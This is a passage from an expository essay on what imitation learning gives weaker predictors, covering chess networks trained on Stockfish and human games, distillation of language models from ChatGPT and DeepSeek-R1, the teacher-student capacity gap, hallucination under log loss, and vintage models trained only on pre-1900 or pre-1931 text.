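Larger networks played better, but the last doubling in size added only 40 Elo points. The largest was still 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it should score about 9% in games between them. Because games soon leave familiar positions, the network can't have reached this level by memorizing, so it must have learned some approximation of what Stockfish's search finds. Ruoss and colleagues didn't know whether still larger networks would close the gap, and thought a network trained this way was unlikely to do much better than its teacher.

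The word "grandmaster" in the first title came from a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish an occasional tactical mistake more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They note that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested such networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

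Ruoss and colleagues also trained two small networks, one to predict the value of every legal move and the other to predict only Stockfish's best move. The value network chose Stockfish's best move 63.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the move-copying network. The difference was much larger on puzzles, which require a sequence of correct moves. The value network solved 83.3% of them and the move-copying network solved 65.7%.

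Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so Stockfish's values supply about 30 training examples, while its best move supplies one. When the researchers gave the methods equal numbers of examples, the results largely confirmed this. Ordinary text is more like the best-move data, because it records the step the author took but usually not how good the other steps would have been. A model learning from proofs has to infer which other steps would also have worked and which would have ruined the proof.

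### Recent attempts to go beyond the teacher

The strongest networks that play without search now come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Leela's recent networks. This design is unrelated to the ChessFormer that learned from weak players. When combined with search, it added more than 100 rating points to Leela and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish.

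Leela's developers train its network to predict how often the search examines each move. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this is an imperfect training target for a network that will play without search, because a frequently examined move isn't necessarily the best choice for a player that can't calculate what follows. They also cite a study of a smaller Leela network in which the middle layers often found the winning move in a puzzle but the final layers replaced it with a safer one.

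They trained the released network further by having it play itself without search, rewarding it for game results while keeping it from dropping moves the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly.

In 71% of the original network's failures, the winning move was its second choice. Further training with reinforcement learning solved some of these near misses, but it never found a winning move that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

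Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone. It improved more at tactics than any other version in the study but lost roughly 260 rating points. Solving more puzzles didn't make it a better player, because most positions in a game don't contain a winning combination.

### Predicting people of every strength

Researchers who want programs to play like people have the opposite aim from Leela's developers. Later models replace Maia's separate networks for different levels with a single one that also receives the players' ratings. Monroe and colleagues compared old and new models on about 884,000 positions from real games. The original Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating, picked the person's move 51.6% of the time, and its successor, Maia-2, 52.0%. Allie reached 55.9% with 355 million parameters and search. The newest, Maia-3, reached 57.1% with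 79 million parameters and no search.

A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%, so making the network 16 times larger added less than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that doubling the size of their model, Allie, had little effect, which they attributed to the limited number of human games available. Some of the remaining error must be unavoidable, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position.

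A network can also predict players much weaker than itself. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) kept a Leela network's parameters fixed and trained additional components that adjust its choice of move based on a written description of the players. The combined system predicts human moves about as well as some specialized models, and its play changes gradually as the rating in the description changes. The system resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who is more able than the character she plays.

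Whether a network plays better or worse than the players it learned to predict depends on how strong those players are. The weakest Maia plays better than the people it learned from, as do two of the three ChessFormers. The networks that learned from strong players play worse than those players. The ratings below can be compared only within a row.

| Network playing without search | Its authors | Authors' level | Network's level |
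|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer, lowest limit | People on Lichess | Up to 1000 | About 1500 |
| Weakest Maia | People on Lichess | 1100 to 1200 | About 1500 |
| ChessFormer, highest limit | People on Lichess | Up to 1500 | About 1500 |
| AlphaGo's imitation network | People on KGS | 6 to 9 dan | Between 2 and 6 dan |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish | 2711 | 2299 |

A likely explanation is that strong players make fewer of the scattered mistakes that greedy decoding removes, and that their best moves often depend on calculation that a network can't do in a single pass. The Maia networks for higher rating bands were barely better at puzzles than the one for the lowest, which loosely fits this explanation. But puzzle scores can differ from playing strength, as the experiment by Miłosz and colleagues shows, so they don't settle how these networks compare over a whole game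 with the players they imitate.

### Forty moves in a row

Accuracy on single moves can also be misleading about a whole game. If moves are independent, an imitator that matches its author on 90% of them will match all 40 moves of a game about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). At Maia-3's accuracy of 57%, it would do so about once in six billion games.

An imitator can play well without choosing the same moves as its author, because its strength depends on how bad its misses are. Suppose one imitator matches a strong player on half of its 40 moves, and each miss lowers its chance of winning by only half a percentage point. Its 20 misses lower it by 10 points in total. Another matches 90% of the moves, but each miss lowers its chance by 10 points, so its four misses lower it by 40. The second predicts better but plays worse. Log loss doesn't correct this, because it depends only on the probability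 given to the move the author played. A predictor that gives the author's move a probability of 0.9 has the same loss whether the other 0.1 goes to an equally good move or to one that loses the queen.

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar calculation the basis of an argument against language models in talks he gave in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

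P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that long answers inevitably go wrong and that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The usual reply is that a model can notice a mistake and repair it. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error and, after an error, a probability r of correcting it, then in a long text the answer is wrong e/(e + r) of the time. If e is 1% and r is 10%, this is about 9%, however long the text becomes. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero. The dispute is therefore about how often models recover, which we can't work out from the error rate alone.

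A chess player who loses a pawn can still play well from the new position, but a mistake that allows checkmate ends the game. Errors can also make further errors more likely. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Leela's training games come from a player that searches, whereas the network without search makes different mistakes and so reaches positions that are rarer in its training data. Training the network on games it plays without search addresses this directly. Ruoss and colleagues' network may suffer less from the problem because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions in ordinary human games, which contain many mistakes.

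The network had a different problem with long games. Under *Expected Creative Surprises*, a commenter had suggested that RYK would play badly because it chose one move at a time and could follow a move made for one plan with a move made for another. Someone replied that most chess engines don't keep a plan between moves either. But engines search again before each move, and the network couldn't. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a win in three moves scored no better than a win in five. In overwhelming positions the network sometimes switched between winning plans, and each extra move was another chance to blunder. They solved this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves once all five had a winning chance above 99%, so the network's teacher helped it finish some of its games.

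It may be harder for a model to recover from a mistake in a written proof than in a chess game. Chess players can't delete a bad move, so game records contain many mistakes and show what people did next. Mathematicians usually remove their mistakes before publishing, which leaves a model trained on finished proofs with few examples of an author noticing an error and going back to fix it. Reasoning systems such as DeepSeek-R1 often write that an earlier step was wrong and then redo it, but they were also trained with reinforcement learning, so this behavior may not come from prediction alone.

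## Small language models trained on a stronger model's text

In distillation, a student language model trains on text written by a stronger teacher model, much as the chess networks learned from Stockfish. Developers mostly do this to get a small model that needs little compute to run, but it also tests whether a weak predictor acquires its author's ability or only the author's style. Because the author and the predictor are both models, researchers can give them the same questions.

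### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from one sharing website. They then trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA to predict ChatGPT's side of the conversations, using up to 150 million tokens.

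About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

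| Further training | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The students did learn style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and a student each explained how one machine-learning method improves on another, using an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as theirs.

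Training on more conversations didn't help much, but starting from a larger base model steadily improved the scores. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and that a student can't close that gap by training on perhaps a thousandth as much text as its base model did. The success of the 6,000 narrow examples fits this argument, because so few examples can't have contained most of the test's answers. They probably taught the student to recall facts it had already learned.

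### A birthday the student doesn't know

Log loss explains why a student would learn to write confident falsehoods. Suppose the teacher can correctly state that a minor politician was born on 14 March, but the student has had no training text about her. The student can predict the words "was born on" almost perfectly, because the teacher always phrases such answers that way, but it can't predict the date. The table treats the date as one token and compares four ways the student could divide its probability.

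| The student's probabilities | Average loss, in bits | Chance of writing the true date | Chance of writing a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 365 days | 8.51 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% for "I don't know", the rest spread over the days | 9.51 | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| 90% for one guessed day, the rest spread over the others | 11.80 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 99% for "I don't know", the rest spread over the days | 15.16 | 0.003% | 1% |

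The student in the last row makes by far the fewest false statements, but it has the highest loss, because the teacher never wrote "I don't know" about this politician. Training therefore pushes the student toward the first row. If it then answers, it writes in the teacher's confident style and gives a date that is almost certainly wrong.

Lowering the temperature helped the chess models because the right move was often the most popular one. For a politician the student hasn't read about, no birthday is much more likely than the others, so greedy decoding would give every such politician whichever date is slightly more common than the rest.

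Repeating the sentence in training could teach the student this one birthday, but not the next politician's. For new names, the student would learn only the habit of stating a date. Gudibande and colleagues cite several researchers who had concluded this, and suggest that it may be better not to train a model on answers from one that knows more, since this trains it to guess.

A teacher that writes "I don't know" when it lacks an answer only partly solves the problem. Suppose it gives the correct birthday for 80% of politicians and writes "I don't know" for the rest. A student that can't predict which politicians are in which group will have the lowest loss if it writes "I don't know" 20% of the time and invents a date 80% of the time. The student has learned how often the teacher lacks an answer, which doesn't help it identify the answers it lacks itself.

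The student in the first row is well calibrated, but nearly every date it writes is false. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved minimum rates at which calibrated predictors of facts must produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even under ideal conditions. A student that has learned to predict human text well, rather than a model's text, will therefore also make up the facts it can't predict.

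Kalai and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why training tends to produce calibration. Suppose we take every response to which a model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities of all responses so they add up to one. If some multiplier would lower the loss, training hasn't finished, and a network that can make such a simple adjustment usually will. Once no multiplier helps, the model is calibrated in their sense. A model that never made an error would have to be badly calibrated, like the student in the last row, so it would predict text worse.

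They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can reward a model for saying "I don't know", which moves it away from the lowest log loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most distilled students that improved at predicting text also became less confident on average, because they put less probability on wrong guesses they had been confident in. A predictor that can't tell which answer is correct should spread probability across the possible answers. This leads to falsehoods only when the model has to choose one answer to write.

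More time to think doesn't remove this problem. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) looked at questions that students had answered correctly before a badly chosen distillation and got wrong afterwards. Fluent but false answers were most common on questions of factual recall. No amount of further computation can recover a missing fact, but a student may manage a calculation such as factoring 8,051 in smaller steps if the teacher writes out the working.

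### Learning from written reasoning

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out long reasoning traces before it answers. It learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then trained six smaller open models on 800,000 samples of R1's output. The smaller models learned only to predict R1's text, with no reinforcement learning afterward.

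The results were much better than those of the ChatGPT imitators. The 32-billion-parameter student, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give the base model's score, but *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the same model with ordinary instruction training, solved only 16.7%.

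| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not trained on R1's text | 16.7% | 84.8% | – |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

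MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions, scoring not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This is consistent with students picking up reasoning more easily than facts, though the science questions also require reasoning.

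DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, without R1's text. After more than 10,000 training steps, it solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. So this model gained more from predicting a stronger author than from practising with rewards. A weak predictor couldn't gain this much from a strong author's text if it learned only how that text looks.

Several differences may explain why R1's students did so much better than ChatGPT's. They started from better base models and trained on more text, and mathematics tests depend less on recall. R1's text also includes the steps leading to its answers. Li, Cao and colleagues got a large part of the improvement with very little data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's traces, and its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters worked about as well as updating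 all of them.

Such a small change suggests that the student already had most of what it needed. In another test, the original model got several attempts at each olympiad problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. With between 2 and 16 attempts, it did about as well as the trained model with one. Llama-3.1-8B, which seldom solved these problems even in eight attempts, gained very little from the same training. So the student mainly learned from the traces how to reliably find answers that were already within its reach.

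### What has to be right in a trace

Li, Cao and colleagues also damaged the traces in various ways to find out which parts a student learns from. They started with 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, and trained a new copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version.

| Training traces | Average on four mathematics tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
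| None | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| "Wait" and similar phrases removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% | 13.3% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% | 10.0% |

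Errors within the steps did little harm, but putting the steps out of order removed the whole benefit. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the student learns the structure of the reasoning, such as when to check a result or return to an earlier point, rather than the content of each step.

The two rows about digits may have the same explanation as the voting in chess. If 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left unchanged, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that favours the most probable digit would still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common, and the student learns to write nonsense. The student may also have kept the arithmetic it knew before, as long as the training didn't consistently contradict it.

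The student trained on shuffled steps imitated little more than the surface of reasoning. More than 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", with nothing before it to reconsider, and the answers referred to calculations and cases that appeared nowhere. A student trained with two thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original model did, with no gain in accuracy. A student can therefore easily learn the vocabulary of reasoning without learning to reason, so that vocabulary is poor evidence that it has learned to think like its teacher.

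Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used invented skills and facts to separate the two more cleanly. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of digits, so a student could learn it only by memorizing it. The skill was to carry out seven table lookups in a branching order, keeping earlier results until they were needed. They trained four models on 20 tables and on simple chains of lookups. From each model they made one teacher that knew five more tables and another that could handle branching, then used these teachers to train copies of the original model.

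In this kind of distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every token. Students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns that appeared in neither their training nor the teacher's. After the same training with a teacher that had no extra skill, students solved 0.7%. Students of the better-informed teacher correctly answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of chains of such questions.

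This failure to learn facts came from the way Tang and Yang measured the gap between student and teacher. They weighted each token by the student's probability, whereas the usual measure, which next-token prediction reduces, weights it by the teacher's. A likely problem with their measure is that if the student gives the right digit almost no probability, the error hardly counts, so training does little to correct it. When they switched to the usual measure, students learned many more of the facts. Next-token prediction can therefore pass on arbitrary facts if they are in the text.

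The teacher's uncertainty can also limit what a student learns. Some students train on a teacher's probabilities for existing text. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that on the facts the teacher was least sure of, this method pushed the student toward the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary next-token training did.

A teacher's reasoning is also less useful to a student if it leaves out steps. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size with almost identical accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%. The second had learned to write much shorter reasoning. In a method that combines rewards with a teacher's preferences, replacing the first teacher with the second lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because the student copied the brevity but couldn't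 skip steps and still reason correctly.

A student model can copy such habits closely. In the chemistry experiment in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the student, Qwen3-8B, initially backtracked in every trace it wrote. After training, it did so in 12.6% of its traces, close to the teacher's 10.6%. The teacher may have backtracked so rarely because it was shown the recorded product of each reaction and had less need to search for the answer, or because its instructions asked for a concise trace. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

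Published proofs pose both difficulties for a predictor. A mathematician knows how her proof ends before she writes it up, and she leaves out steps that her readers can fill in but a weaker model may not be able to.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

If a student can only follow steps of a certain size, a weaker teacher might suit it better. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested it by giving the same 7,500 mathematics problems to different teachers and keeping only the problems that both teachers in a comparison solved. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

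| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. Small students also did better with smaller teachers, and larger students with larger teachers, though the differences for small students were mostly slight. Training changed the students' probabilities most for words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which again suggests a change in style. One 3-billion-parameter student did best with a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short solutions,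 which raised its average score to 45.9.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same code and data but also tested the students before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made them worse, whichever teacher they learned from, so the original comparison mostly shows which teacher did less damage. The students had already been trained extensively on instructions, and the new text may have damaged what they had learned.

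Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far better than the students, and let each teacher contribute every example it solved. When they compared a large teacher with a small one, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and on eight of these the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. When they compared long traces with short ones, only two of ten tasks showed this pattern. If one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students were at least as good as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. The test sets were small, so the counts are rough.

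Other comparisons also find that stronger teachers don't reliably produce better students. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), models with 671 and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B, and R1 often gave little benefit to a student with 3 billion parameters. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) tries to train the teacher to write more like the student without losing its ability to reason.

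### The capacity gap as a formula

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the capacity gap in log loss rather than test scores. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities for each next token of web text, and Busbridge and colleagues then measured how well they predicted real text. This formula fitted the results to within about 1%:

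L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁M))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. M is the loss the student would have reached by training on the same amount of human text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data.

The first term is the author ceiling, because a student with unlimited parameters and data would match the teacher's loss. Everything after the plus sign is how far the student falls short of its teacher, so it describes the predictor ceiling. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves. The factor in square brackets rises from near zero when the teacher is much weaker than the student to near one when the teacher is much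 stronger.

A better teacher therefore has a lower loss, but the student falls further short of it. In an invented example, three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and a student's loss is higher than theirs by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45. The student's losses are then 2.65, 2.55 and 2.65, so the middle teacher is best for this student. A larger student would come closer to the strongest teacher and might do best with that one.

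A teacher's size and amount of training affected its students only through its loss. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, and that a difference in size is only one way to produce it. But *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that, on test scores, the smaller of two equally good teachers produced better students. In that study, a student's errors were nearly proportional to its teacher's, and larger students made fewer errors.

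In some runs, a student predicted real text better than the teacher whose probabilities it had learned from, although the formula always gives the student a higher loss than its teacher. Training directly on human text catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and computation, because that text doesn't contain the teacher's errors.

### Too little training or too small a network?

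A small student model may fail because it was trained on too few examples. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through the Valley* by training nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's traces.

After training on 8,000 traces, every model got worse. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3-1B lost about three quarters of its accuracy, and even a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 50% to 45%. The models learned the style first. In the Qwen models, the share of answers containing some reflection on earlier steps rose from under 5% to about 75%. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. It often wrote "wait" and restated an equation, then made a similar mistake again. LeCun's formula applies well to such a model, because longer answers give it many more chances to go wrong and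 it can't correct its errors, even though it has learned the words for doing so.

Training on more examples undid most of the damage. The 14-billion-parameter model scored well above its original level after 16,000 traces, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly exceeded its own after 32,000. Answers also became shorter. Luo and colleagues suspect that models copy superficial patterns first and learn the structure of the reasoning later. In the experiment by Li, Yue and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter student that struggled with long traces had seen at most 7,500 of them, so too little data is a good explanation for its failure.

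Too little training data is a weaker explanation for the smallest models' losses. After training on 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14% before any of this training, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%. Both had recovered somewhat from their lowest scores, and they might have recovered fully with more data, since nobody in these studies trained such small models on the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used.

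Extra data also brings smaller and smaller gains. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.8% to 79.7% as its training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. The limit could come from this set of examples rather than from the network. The formula of Busbridge and colleagues does imply a limit for the network, because A/N^α remains as D grows and B/D^β approaches zero. A student of a given size therefore falls short of a strong teacher however much it trains. The formula describes average log loss on web text, so it doesn't predict how well a model with half a billion parameters could eventually do mathematics.

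A larger student or longer training would not help with the politician's birthday if the date never appeared in the student's training text. A larger student trained on more of the web is more likely to have been trained on the date, which is one reason Gudibande and colleagues got more improvement from better base models than from training on additional ChatGPT conversations.

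## Models trained on old text and asked for later discoveries

A model can't work out a politician's birthday if its training text never mentions it, but it might work out other things that the text leaves out. Brahe's journal contained evidence for the laws of planetary motion before anyone had stated them. To test whether prediction can teach a model to find such things, researchers train it only on text from before a chosen year and ask it for later discoveries. They call such a model a vintage language model, a phrase from the AI safety researcher Owain Evans.

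### The Einstein test

The best-known version of the test comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion at the Indian Institute of Science that February, he proposed training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis considers this a true test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He thought the systems of the time would clearly fail and that one able to pass was still a few years away.

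Other researchers published a fuller procedure that May. A committee chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge that existed before it, and the AI system learns only from that collection. The testers then describe the problem scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which old findings would matter. They give the system the results of any experiment it requests, provided scientists of the period could have carried it out. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

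The cutoff is necessary because a modern model has already read about the later discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this helps. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI pairs of rival explanations and asked which of the two was a reinterpretation. One pair set Einstein's account of fast-moving bodies against that of Hendrik Lorentz, who kept the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light waves. Two other pairs came from the history of science, and the last two were invented. When the model could see the real names, it chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers disguised the names, it chose correctly in 48%, about as often as by guessing. Even then, it got the relativity pair right every time, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called, so a modern model that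 seems to rediscover relativity may only be remembering it.

The cutoff year also affects how much the model has to discover. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. General relativity grew out of that idea, which would already be in the training text of a model trained on everything up to 1911. The model would still have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein several more years. A model whose text stops at 1900 would also have to find special relativity and the 1907 idea.

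### Machina Mirabilis

For *Machina Mirabilis*, a project published in April 2026, Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then trained it further with a modern model judging its answers. Hla tested the trained model on four problems that physicists solved only later.

Some answers came close. The model wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Physicists built quantum theory and general relativity on these two ideas, but the model didn't develop either into a theory. Hla also found that the model favoured classical terms over the correct ones where the old and new physics differ. Hla concluded that the model was probably parroting plausible words.

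Training on old text should produce this preference, since most physicists before 1900 wrote that light was a wave. Even a model that had worked out the quantum theory of light would rarely state it when continuing an ordinary Victorian textbook. A prompt dated in the future might elicit it.

An occasional correct sentence is weak evidence of discovery. Suppose 90% of a model's answers describe light as waves, and the other 10% are split equally among ten other ideas, one of which is that light consists of packets of energy. Someone who reads 300 answers can expect to find the right idea about three times, since it appears in 1% of them, but the model is no more likely to produce it than any one of the nine wrong ideas.

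*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters trained on about 30 million tokens of geocentric text, which places the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model still sometimes wrote that the Earth moves, though less often after further training on geocentric astronomy. It also stated the geocentric view in only 3.3% of its outputs before the further training and 1.9% after it. The researchers suspect that a model this small can't keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. Its remarks about a moving Earth were probably recombined phrases rather than conclusions.

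The judge in Hla's experiment is another reason for caution. It was a modern model trained on text that includes modern physics, and if it favored answers that fit that physics, its choices passed some of it on. Picking the best of eight answers can convey up to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Singling out one of ten ideas about light takes about 3.3 bits, so in principle two choices would be enough. How much the judge contributed depends on what it rewarded, but training on thousands of its judgments could convey a lot.

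### talkie and the surprise of later events

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a larger vintage model the same month in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They measured how well the model anticipated later events in general, rather than asking it for one great discovery. They calculated talkie's surprisal, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

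A model that predicted more of the future should show a smaller rise in surprisal. But surprisal covers every word of a description, including names. A model trained on text up to 1930 might assign a high probability to people landing on the Moon one day and still have high surprisal on "Apollo 11" and "Neil Armstrong". The rise therefore reflects failures to predict both the events and the names attached to them.

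*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. The researchers measured surprisal on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. For each of the three vintage models they plotted, surprisal began to rise for events dated shortly before the cutoff and stayed higher for later ones, while for a modern model it stayed flat or fell slightly.

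In the most careful study of this measure, *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840. Liu tested it on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled in the twentieth century, with annals running from 1645 to 1911. Surprisal can rise for reasons other than the cutoff, since some passages are harder for any model, so Liu divided this model's surprisal by a modern model's. The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For four other modern models, the same calculation gave a difference of about 1% or less between the two periods.

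The cutoff may not explain that rise, because several other models trained mostly on old text showed rises of 9% to 20%, even though their text didn't stop at 1840. One of them had trained on a collection that contained the test history. The rise for Liu's model also started too early, in the 1820s, because the court chronicles that make up most of its Qing material end in 1820.

Liu then trained smaller models to separate the possible causes. The first was trained on the same books as the main model, and the second on those books plus later court records and other late books, which added only 2.7% more text. The rise in surprisal was 33% for the first model and 16% for the second, and their results differed only on events from the 1820s onward, where the added records begin. A third model, trained on books up to 1644, had 17% higher surprisal than the first on events after 1840, though neither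 was trained on text about those years. The first model's training text included far more official Qing prose, which made the wording of the annals easier to predict.

Surprisal on text about later events mostly reflects how much the model was trained on the sources behind that text and how well it has learned their style. Low surprisal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model forecast the events.

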